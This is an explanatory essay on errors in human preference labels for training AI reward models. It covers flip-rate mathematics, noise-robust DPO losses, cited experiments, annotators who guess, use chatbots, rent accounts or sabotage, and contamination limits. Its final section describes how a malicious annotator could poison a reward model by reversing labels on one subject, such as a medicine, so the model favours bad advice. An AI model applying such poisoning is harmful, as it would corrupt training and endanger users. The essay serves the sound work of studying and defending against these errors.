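In simulated robotics, researchers can compare human labels with a reward computed by the simulator. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for two datasets in which people compared clips of a robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other, while random labels would have contradicted it in about 50%.

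Yang and colleagues treat these contradictions as noise and say that poor label quality limited their method's performance. But random guessing would give a rate of about 50%, so it doesn't explain 60% well. Annotators may have rewarded something visible in the clips, such as smooth movement, that the simulator's reward didn't measure. A mistake in recording the labels could also push the rate above 50%.

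Policies trained on these labels still performed fairly well. On the dataset with 60% contradictions, the researchers' method scored 70.2, against 76.3 for an earlier method, and on the other dataset it scored 89.0 against 75.1. When they deliberately reversed labels in a different simulation, performance fell as the share of reversed labels approached half. The human labels may therefore have contained useful information that the reward didn't capture, or the policies may have learned the skill mainly from the recorded movements, which both methods also used for training. Agreement rates wouldn't show which explanation is right, because two annotators who independently contradicted the reward 60% of the time would agree on 52% of pairs, the same share as two who contradicted it 40% of the time.

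## What random label errors do to training

Random label errors slow a model's learning more than they teach it the wrong preferences. If annotators accidentally reverse a quarter of their labels, most labels still favor the better answer, but the developer needs at least four times as many labels for the model to learn as much as it would from error-free ones.

### The price of a flip

A simple model splits labelling into two stages. The annotator first makes the choice they would make with full attention, which is A with probability p. A slip then reverses the label with probability ε. The recorded label favours A with probability

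q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

Suppose attentive annotators would choose the firm email to the landlord 75% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, it gets only 62.5% of the recorded labels, which halves its margin above 50% from 25 percentage points to 12.5. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as many labels.

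When a pair is nearly even, each label carries (1 − 2ε)² of the information in a clean one. For other pairs, the number of noisy labels that match one clean label is

N = 1 + ε(1 − ε) / [(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p)]

This formula comes from Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Here, that quantity is the difference between the two answers' scores.

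| Flip rate | Nearly even pair (p = 50%) | Landlord emails (p = 75%) | Clear favourite (p = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 16% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| 40% | 25 | 33 | 127 |

Random label errors remove more information from pairs with a clear favourite, because the few labels for the other answer indicate how strong the preference is. If 95% of correct labels favour answer A, 5 in 100 favour answer B. When 25% of labels are flipped at random, 27 or 28 in 100 favour B, and about 24 of those are errors.

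However, a majority vote can still easily identify the better answer when the preference for it is strong. If 95% of annotators prefer it and 25% of labels are flipped, a vote of about 11 annotators picks it 95% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the same confidence takes nearly 1,100 annotators, up from about 270 without flips. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), a theoretical paper, reaches a compatible conclusion about whole datasets: training tolerates flips when preferred and rejected answers are well separated, but is much more sensitive to them when the two overlap.

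For nearly even pairs, these factors make a $4 label with a 25% flip rate as good value as a perfect label at $16. A developer could pay almost 85% more per label for annotators who err 16% of the time instead of 25% and still get better value.

Random flips also shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. Given enough labels, ordinary training learns q instead of p. At a 25% flip rate, the firm email's lead falls from 1.1 to 0.51, and no lead can exceed 1.1, however strongly people prefer one answer. The two answers stay in the same order as long as ε is below one half, but large leads shrink proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't restore the original leads.

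Random label flips shrink the score gaps between responses, and the shrunken gaps are inconsistent with each other. If response A's true score is 1.1 above B's and B's is 1.1 above C's, then A's is 2.2 above C's. With 25% of labels flipped, the labels imply gaps of 0.51 between A and B, 0.51 between B and C, and 0.85 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to 1.02 rather than 0.85, so no three scores can produce all three gaps, and the reward model can only fit them approximately.

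The results above assume that slips are independent, equally likely in both directions and equally common on every pair. If slips favour the longer answer, for example, they bias the labels, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that bias. Deliberate flips also break the assumptions, because an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats them separately from annotation noise. A flip rate calculated from disagreement can also be too high for these formulas, because disagreement includes differences of opinion as well as slips.

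### One label each or several

A developer with a fixed number of labels can spread them over many pairs or collect several on each of a few. Suppose three annotators label the same pair, would all choose the same answer with full attention, and each slip 25% of the time. Their majority vote is wrong with probability

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

If each label independently has a 25% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three labels on one pair is wrong 15.6% of the time. That vote is worth (1 − 2 × 0.156)², or 0.47, of a clean label. Three single labels on different pairs are worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 together.

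| Flip rate | One pair, majority of three | Three pairs, one label each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 2.43 |
| 16% | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Labeling the same comparison three times comes closer to matching three single labels on different comparisons as errors become more common, but under these assumptions the majority vote is never worth more than three quarters as much. Part of the loss comes from the vote itself, which treats 2–1 and 3–0 splits alike. At a 25% flip rate, a reward model that uses the full count gets 0.52 instead of 0.47, still less than the 0.75 from three single labels. Spreading labels across comparisons also exposes the reward model to more prompts, which this calculation doesn't include. OpenAI's practice of collecting one label for most comparisons therefore made sense for training.

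If the pairs themselves are expensive, labelling each one three times can be better value than labelling more pairs once. At a 25% flip rate, this happens when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a single label, or about $5 if a label costs $4. Having a model write two answers to an existing prompt usually costs far less than that. But if a specialist has spent three hours writing the prompt, it is worth paying for several opinions on the answers.

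Repetition is also worth paying for in test sets. Suppose a reward model picks the right answer 90% of the time. On a test set with 25% flips, it scores

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 70%

A perfect reward model would score 75%. More test pairs would make these figures more precise but no closer to the true accuracies, and the developer can't correct them without knowing ε. If the developer took the majority of three labels for each pair, the two models would score about 77% and 84%. Test sets are fairly small, and a developer can reuse one for many models, so the extra labels cost little per use.

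Finally, the Dawid–Skene method for estimating annotators' error rates needs some repeated labels, though a small shared sample can be enough.

### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

The formulas describe how precisely labels determine a score, but a large network might also memorise wrong labels. Researchers test this by adding known errors to a dataset, often by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs picked at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol.

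The most systematic of these studies is Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), from Google. (This is a different Gao from the one who studied over-optimised reward models.) They trained a small, 770-million-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts or act as a helpful assistant. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The researchers grouped these into four pairs, and an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the correct labels. They then introduced label errors at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the small model with DPO, and used the gold model to measure how often the small model's answers after DPO beat its answers from before.

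Up to a flip rate of 30%, each increase of ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model slightly worse.

This pattern fits the (1 − 2ε)² rule. For nearly even pairs, 100,000 labels are worth 16,000 clean ones at a flip rate of 30%, 4,000 at 40%, 1,000 at 45% and none at 50%. Because of diminishing returns, losing the first 84,000 lowers performance less than losing the last few thousand. The study's often-cited finding that ten points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points applies only at flip rates well above most estimates for paid annotators.

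Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of label error. The first flipped labels uniformly at random. The second drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, with a temperature that set how random the choices were. The third added random noise to the gold scores before comparing them. The second and third put most of their errors on pairs with close scores. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm.

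At a temperature of 1, the simulated annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences exactly. Interpolating between the paper's temperature settings suggests that this annotator would contradict the gold model's order on roughly 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the assistant pairs. A developer who counted every contradiction as a mistake would therefore measure a high flip rate even though the annotator had made no mistakes.

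Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, didn't help. Dropping close pairs helped against the two kinds of error that concentrate on them, even when this removed more than half the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike. But the researchers used the gold model to decide which pairs were close. A developer would have to rely on a weaker model, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

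In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2, using grades from −3 to 3 that record which answer the annotator preferred and how strongly. In one test they replaced a share of the grades with random ones, and in another they moved grades up or down by one step. They measured accuracy on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, where guessing gets about 50%.

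A random grade reverses the preference three times in seven, leaves it unchanged three times in seven, and produces a tie one time in seven. If a tie counts as half a flip, replacing half of the grades with random ones is equivalent to a flip rate of 25%.

| Grades replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
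| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

As in the Google study, accuracy falls slowly at first and collapses near 50%. Afsharrad and colleagues also report strong robustness to one-step shifts, with RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they shifted every grade. But a one-step shift can at most turn a slight preference into a tie, so the result is little evidence of robustness to flips. It also doesn't cover annotators who consistently exaggerate, because the shifts went up and down equally often.

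The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences in these results may be chance. The model trained on entirely shifted grades scored slightly higher than the one trained on clean grades, and nearly eight points higher on reasoning, which is hard to explain as a benefit of corrupted data.

### Losses that allow for flips

A developer who knows roughly how often labels flip can build that knowledge into training. Let P be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. The ordinary loss for that label is −ln P. Three alternatives use ε:

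Conservative loss = −(1 − ε) ln P − ε ln(1 − P)

Robust loss = [−(1 − ε) ln P + ε ln(1 − P)] / (1 − 2ε)

Flip-likelihood loss = −ln[(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)]

Eric Mitchell proposed the conservative loss for DPO in 2023. It is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that treats each label as slightly uncertain instead of fully certain. For any single label, the loss stops raising P once P reaches 1 − ε, so one annotator's click can't make the model very confident.

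Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced the robust loss in *Provably Robust DPO*. It subtracts the amount that flipped labels are expected to contribute, and its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. The flip-likelihood loss instead measures how probable the recorded label is, allowing for flips.

The landlord emails show how the losses differ. Suppose the reward model's scores already give A the correct 75% chance of being preferred, and a quarter of labels are flipped at random. Then 62.5% of labels favour A. In the table, a positive push raises A's lead and a negative push lowers it.

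| Loss | Push from a label for A | Push from a label for B | Average push | Where A's chance settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.125 | 62.5% |
| Conservative | 0 | −0.50 | −0.19 | 56% |
| Robust | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0 | 75% |
| Flip-likelihood | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 | 75% |

The ordinary loss lowers a correct score, and the conservative loss lowers it further. Conservative training may still be useful if the main danger is that the network memorises individual labels, but it doesn't recover the true preference, which the other two losses do if ε is correct.

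The flip-likelihood loss is biased, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, because its average doesn't equal the clean loss. But Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Human Preferences Flip* that, with the right ε, it has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss. For a developer who only needs the scores at the end of training, sharing that minimum matters more than being unbiased.

No loss function can recover the information lost to flipped labels. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that if a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the robust loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to get the same guarantee as with clean labels. When 25% of labels are flipped, this is again a factor of four.

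In a test on film reviews, GPT-2 Large, a small and now very old language model, had to continue a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the correct labels and the final scores. The training set had 10,000 pairs, with close pairs removed, and each label had a 40% chance of being flipped.

| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flips | Conservative | Robust |
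|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best with both PPO and DPO, while the conservative loss helped PPO and hurt DPO. The test was favourable because the researchers flipped the labels themselves and knew that ε was 40%. At that rate, 10,000 labels are worth at most about 400 clean ones, so an almost perfect result also shows that the task, learning a positive tone, was easy.

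The flip rate in real data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 10% to 40% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and got the best accuracy with 10%. With a seven-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 46% with the ordinary loss, 39% with the conservative loss and 51% with the robust loss. The conservative loss might have done better with a different value, because they chose 10% to suit the robust loss and used it for both.

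Overestimating the flip rate is risky. Suppose the true rate is 16% and the developer sets it to 25%. The robust loss then settles on an 84% chance for the firm email instead of 75%. For a pair with a true preference of 95%, the target becomes 111%, which no probability can reach, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it. Even with the right ε, the robust loss for a single label falls without limit as P approaches 1. The loss works only if the network can't fit each label separately, and a large network trained with many passes over the same data is more likely to do so.

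### Errors that cluster on hard pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 45%, so the average is 25%. A hard pair might contain two programs, one of which has a subtle bug that an expert would catch. Suppose also that attentive experts would choose A 95% of the time in both groups.

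| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True preference for A | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary loss settles at | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| Conservative loss, ε = 25% | 70% | 52% |
| Robust loss, ε = 25% | aims for 131% | 59% |

Correcting for label errors with a single flip rate overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones. The reward model would then assign very large reward differences to qualities that every annotator can judge and almost none to a bug that is hard to spot. An average flip rate is therefore a poor guide to what the model will learn about difficult work.

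A separate ε for each pair would solve the problem in principle, but with one label per pair, a developer can't tell a label chosen at random (ε = 50%) from a pair on which attentive annotators split evenly (p = 50%), since both give q = 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the flip rate depends on a few measurable features: how long the answers are, how predictable the model finds their text, and how far apart the model scores them. They alternate between training the policy with the flip-likelihood loss and estimating how these features relate to flips.

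To test the method, they reversed up to 40% of labels in two datasets. The flips weren't random within each kind of pair. A formula based on the features gave every pair a flip probability, and the researchers reversed all pairs above a threshold. They then trained a model with one billion parameters and measured how often it ranked two answers correctly on a clean test set. These are the results for HH_Golden, a dataset with about 42,500 pairs in which the better answer is usually obvious:

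| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2% | 93.2% | 82.5% | 73.3% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Separate flip rate per pair | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

A model that learned every reversed label as if it were true would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on the corrupted datasets, and ordinary DPO came close to those scores. Whole groups of similar pairs in these datasets had the wrong label, so the model learned the wrong preference for those groups. These errors are closer to a shared bias than to uniform random flips. Uniform flips leave most similar pairs correctly labelled, so a model can still learn the right order from them.

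The near-perfect results in the bottom row also depend on the flips being predictable. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving their estimator only the length features, but it still used the same kind of formula that had produced the flips. Real mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple formula. The method also needs a reasonable starting policy, because it uses that policy to judge which labels look wrong. With 20% of labels reversed, skipping a warm-up phase for the flip estimator cut accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

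A model can rank answers poorly and still write good ones. Reversing 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset reduced ordinary DPO's ranking accuracy from 68% to 52%, but its win rate against the starting model only fell from 67% to 64%. On HH_Golden, however, reversing 40% of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 27%.

### Leaving the worst-fitting labels out

SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, searches for labels that contradict what the reward model predicts for similar answers, and leaves a fixed share of the data out of each training step. It doesn't need a formula for where errors occur. It builds on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another.

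A frozen language model first turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, z, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The method then computes the cost of matching the label on answer i with the reward model's prediction for answer j:

cost = (distance between z_i and z_j)² + loss(label i, prediction j)

A match has a low discrepancy when the texts are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the labels, choosing the matches with the lowest total discrepancy, and trains the reward model on them. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags.

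They tested it on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, after converting each answer's rating to "high" or "low" and flipping 20% of the training labels in each direction. The mean squared error on clean test data fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But the best results from 15 rival methods were 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so a developer could get most of the improvement with other methods.

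The improvement carried over to policies, though less strongly. Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B and had another language model judge its replies to harmful requests. The share of safe replies rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one benchmark, from 65.8% to 68.4% on another and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a third.

These experiments used ratings of single answers, not preference labels. If a developer based κ on the doubtful 39% that Cleanlab flagged in Anthropic's data, each training step would leave out more than a third of the data, including many correct labels.

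SelectiveRM also relies on correct labels agreeing with one another more than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail if the errors follow a consistent pattern. That could happen on hard pairs even without malicious annotators. If most annotators miss the same kind of bug, SelectiveRM, like Cleanlab, may reject the few correct labels.

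## Annotators who guess, use AI or sabotage

Some wrong labels come from annotators acting in bad faith, meaning they knowingly present a label as their own judgment when it isn't. Some guess because they earn more if they finish sooner, and some let a chatbot choose. Others sell or lend their account to a stranger who works under their name, and a few want to make the model worse.

### Which labels go wrong

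Suppose an honest annotator picks the wrong answer on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones. Someone with the same ability who guesses, or who tries to pick the worse answer, would have a different pattern of errors across easy and hard pairs.

| Annotator | Wrong on easy pairs | Wrong on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 45% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Tries to pick the worse answer | 95% | 55% |

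Saboteurs have to recognise the better answer to avoid it, so on hard pairs their labels look much like everyone else's. On easy pairs, the labels of annotators who guess, use AI or sabotage differ clearly.

Guessing does less damage than sabotage. If guessers supply 10% of the labels and everyone else labels perfectly, the overall flip rate is 5%, compared with 10% if the same share comes from saboteurs who reverse every choice. On nearly even pairs, the developer would need about 1.2 times as many labels to make up for the guessers and about 1.6 times as many for the saboteurs.

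A chatbot's labels may be quite accurate, but annotators who use the same chatbot all copy its biases. If two of the three annotators on a pair paste it into the same chatbot, the chatbot's answer becomes the majority label. As with any shared bias, the agreement rate may even rise. The developer also pays human rates for labels it could have bought directly from the chatbot.

Shared accounts leave no fixed pattern, because the other person using the account may judge better or worse than its holder. An error rate estimated for a shared account combines the errors of everyone who uses it. One person with several accounts can also outvote an honest annotator.

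### Spam at data vendors

In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google, a report Landymore summarises in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Specialists were supposed to staff the programme, Bulba Experts, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

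A former queue manager, who reviewed contributors' work, told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees some projects required. Scale's staff once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, and there were too few reviewers to find them all. Former contractors said that Scale still paid many of the spammers, and that some of those it caught came back using a VPN to hide their location.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. In the statement, quoted in *AI Management* (2025), he said the documents showed that Scale had safeguards to remove spam before sending anything to customers. This is consistent with contributors having submitted spam. Scale may have paid for a great deal of junk and thrown most of it away, and Landymore gives no figure for how much reached Google. The documents also describe written work, so they are only indirect evidence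 about preference labels.

A Chinese case, if true, is more extreme. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order from a leading Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan (about $7) each. The first contractor resold the work at 30 yuan an item, the next passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did it earned 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3% to 6% of what the developer paid. Because buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of an order, the contractors allegedly took great care over the first 5% and filled in the other 95% with a script.

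Huxiu credits the story to another outlet, 硅星人, and names neither the developer nor the contractors. Much of the rest of the article relies on unnamed insiders. If 95% of the items were padding, even a random sample of ten would almost certainly include some, so the trick could work only if the buyer inspected just the first items in the delivery or couldn't recognise padding.

Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher named in the article, says that a few leading firms do hire experts, but many small data start-ups sell almost only model-generated data, which a person at most glances at before delivery. If so, the vendor itself is using AI to do the work, and dismissing dishonest annotators wouldn't help.

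### Letting a chatbot do the work

Researchers began measuring annotators' use of chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text.

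A follow-up on Prolific, a platform for research studies, produced a similar figure. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 168 people the same kind of task without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used it. They then tested ways to discourage AI use with another 720 people. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when they directly asked people not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

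The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others (40% versus 31%), but they were also more alike (45.6% versus 27.1% on a measure of homogeneity). A developer who checked summaries one at a time might therefore prefer the AI-written ones, and would notice the loss of independent judgment only by comparing many of them.

More recent evidence is less direct. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of AI use, though this doesn't show what share of workers used it. Among researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen such signs, perhaps because they had run more studies. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in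 parts of the survey.

Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The real share may be higher, because in the 2023 follow-up only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, admitted it.

None of these studies measured preference labels. An annotator who only has to choose between two short emails saves less time by using a chatbot than one who has to write a summary, but reviewers also have no writing to check for signs of AI. When a task also requires written critiques, as Project Lily's does, annotators have more reason to use AI and reviewers have a better chance of noticing it.

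The clearest evidence from AI training itself comes from a 404 Media investigation by Cox, who found that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI. One contractor reported seeing colleagues use it and lose their jobs for it "all the time". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

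Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI declined to comment. These accounts show that contractors break the rule and that vendors enforce it, but not how common violations are. One contractor said "tons" of people were caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%.

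Some annotators accused of using AI may not have used it. Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' accounts of their jobs, describes people on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, who were asked to write as if they were an AI. Those who did this well risked being accused of cheating because their writing was "too good for a human being".

### Borrowed and rented accounts

Outlier bases pay on what is customary in a worker's country, so an American or European account is worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts.

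Posing as a buyer, they paid $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The seller demanded another $30, which they paid, then another $50, and never handed over the account. Part of this market is therefore fraud against would-be workers, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of shared accounts.

The reporters also posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. Six people in Kenya got in touch. One said that the owner of a Canadian account paid them 50%, and another, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts. They said they got around location checks with residential proxies, which make someone appear to be connecting from a home in another country.

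Outlier replied that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. According to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the work.

People who rent an account have some reason to work carefully, since they would lose their income if it were suspended. The Kenyan worker on the Canadian account said good work was the way to avoid suspension. But a developer that pays for Canadians' views on whether an email sounds too blunt would unknowingly get someone else's views instead.

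### Deliberate sabotage

A fourth contractor who spoke to Cox gave the only first-hand account of sabotage here. This person has trained models for various unnamed AI companies, and said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer. They felt guilty about doing this kind of work and wanted to sabotage the models' training. If they guessed half the time and picked the worst answer the other half, about 73% of their labels on easy pairs would be wrong.

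The contractor doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too, but told Cox that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The doubt is reasonable if the sabotage is rare and spread over all kinds of prompts. If one annotator in a hundred reverses every choice, labels on pairs that split annotators almost evenly lose about 4% of their information. Someone who targeted particular prompts could do more harm.

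There is no public figure for the share of preference labels that annotators sabotage, though a single anonymous confession shows that it happens. Early agreement rates put a loose upper limit on that share. If 16% of annotators always picked the worse answer and everyone else always picked the better one, two random annotators would agree on 73% of pairs, which is close to the rates OpenAI reported for its summaries and for InstructGPT. Sabotage in those projects was probably much rarer than 16%, because mistakes and differences of taste must explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI selected and trained those labellers itself, so the limit may not hold for projects with ten thousand contractors.

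### Pay, deadlines and instructions

Companies tend to describe bad-faith labelling as misconduct by individuals, while workers often blame working conditions. The most obvious reason to cheat is pay per task. If a comparison pays $1, an annotator who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and one who guesses in 20 seconds earns $180. Even if the vendor paid only for correct choices, the guesser would make about $90 an hour until someone noticed, because about half the guesses would be right.

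Mindrift, another training platform, pays for each accurately completed task rather than by the hour, according to Arends and Cleary, who investigated it for Africa Uncensored. Many workers told them they had waited weeks or months for tasks after joining. The company replied that the supply of work fluctuates with demand. Such scarcity gives annotators a further reason to rush through as many tasks as possible before they run out.

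Hourly pay doesn't necessarily solve this if the vendor sets a time for each task. For the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025, whose median wage was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus said that someone who takes ten minutes over a five-minute task is paid for five, so in practice the pay is still per task.

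A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Reading 1,250 words at 250 words a minute would take all five minutes. A Guardian article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater of Google's AI products who had ten minutes for each of dozens of daily tasks, many involving distressing content. An annotator who skims under these limits may choose the same answer as one who guesses out of laziness.

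Insecure work could discourage cheating, because annotators fear losing the job, or encourage it, because that same fear makes careful, slow work risky. Among those AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 31% had been suspended at some point, and 88% of that group received no pay while suspended. Annotators who expect a project to end soon also have less to lose if they are caught cheating. In November 2025, Mercor closed a project with thousands of contractors, citing changes in its scope, and then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to Ngo's *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similar insecurity among specialists who earn $150 an hour.

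Nobody knows how much bad-faith labelling these conditions cause. The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted the most dissatisfied workers, and it didn't compare respondents' conditions with the quality of their labels. Habit also matters. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, which paid £10 an hour, people who often used chatbots in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use one for the task.

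Unclear instructions produce bad labels even from people who are trying to do the job well. Only 14% of the workers surveyed said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and only 13% said they were adequately trained for every task they received. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. Some instructions require judgments that annotators can't make. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers that they lacked the expertise to assess. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows this rule can still miss a mistake in the part they didn't understand.

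## How much damage a malicious annotator can do

A malicious annotator does far more harm by reversing labels on one subject than by reversing the same number at random. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 600 concern a particular medicine. If an annotator reverses 500 labels at random, about three of them will concern the medicine. If the two responses in each pair are almost equally likely to be preferred, the dataset loses about 2% of its information, which the developer could replace by buying 2,000 more labels. But if all 500 reversed labels concern the medicine, and everyone else labels correctly, 500 of the 600 labels on it are wrong, and the reward model will score bad advice about the medicine above good advice.

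The attacker might need fewer than 500 labels. If honest annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time, 450 of the 600 labels favour it, and reversing 150 of those produces a tie. Those 150 labels are 0.15% of the dataset, too few to change the overall agreement rate noticeably.

### What more data cannot fix

Statisticians study this problem with Huber's contamination model, in which most of the data is honest and an adversary can fill the remaining share, η, with anything.

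Suppose attentive annotators would choose the firm email to the landlord 75% of the time, and an adversary who supplies 5% of the labels always picks the other one. The firm email then gets 0.95 × 75%, or 71.25%, of the labels. It would get the same share if the true preference were 69.7% and the adversary always picked the firm email. Any true preference between 69.7% and 75% fits the data. With a million labels, the developer could measure the 71.25% very precisely but couldn't narrow that range.

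A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for random flips, but knowing η isn't enough, because the adversary chooses the direction.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives a general version of this argument. No amount of data can separate two possible truths if the probabilities they imply differ by no more than η/(1 − η). At 5% contamination that is 5.3 percentage points, which is the gap between 69.7% and 75%. For someone estimating m averages from n observations that follow a bell curve, the squared error can't reliably fall below a constant times

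max(m/n, η²)

The first term shrinks as the data grows, and the second stays the same. Ignoring constants, the two terms for a single average are equal at 400 observations if η is 5%, and at 40,000 if η is 0.5%. Beyond that point, more data with the same η hardly helps.

A similar limit applies to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on data recorded in advance. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved that the worst-case loss is at least proportional to the corrupted share of the data, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to preference labels. Its method repeatedly drops the labels that fit the reward model worst, then refits the model.

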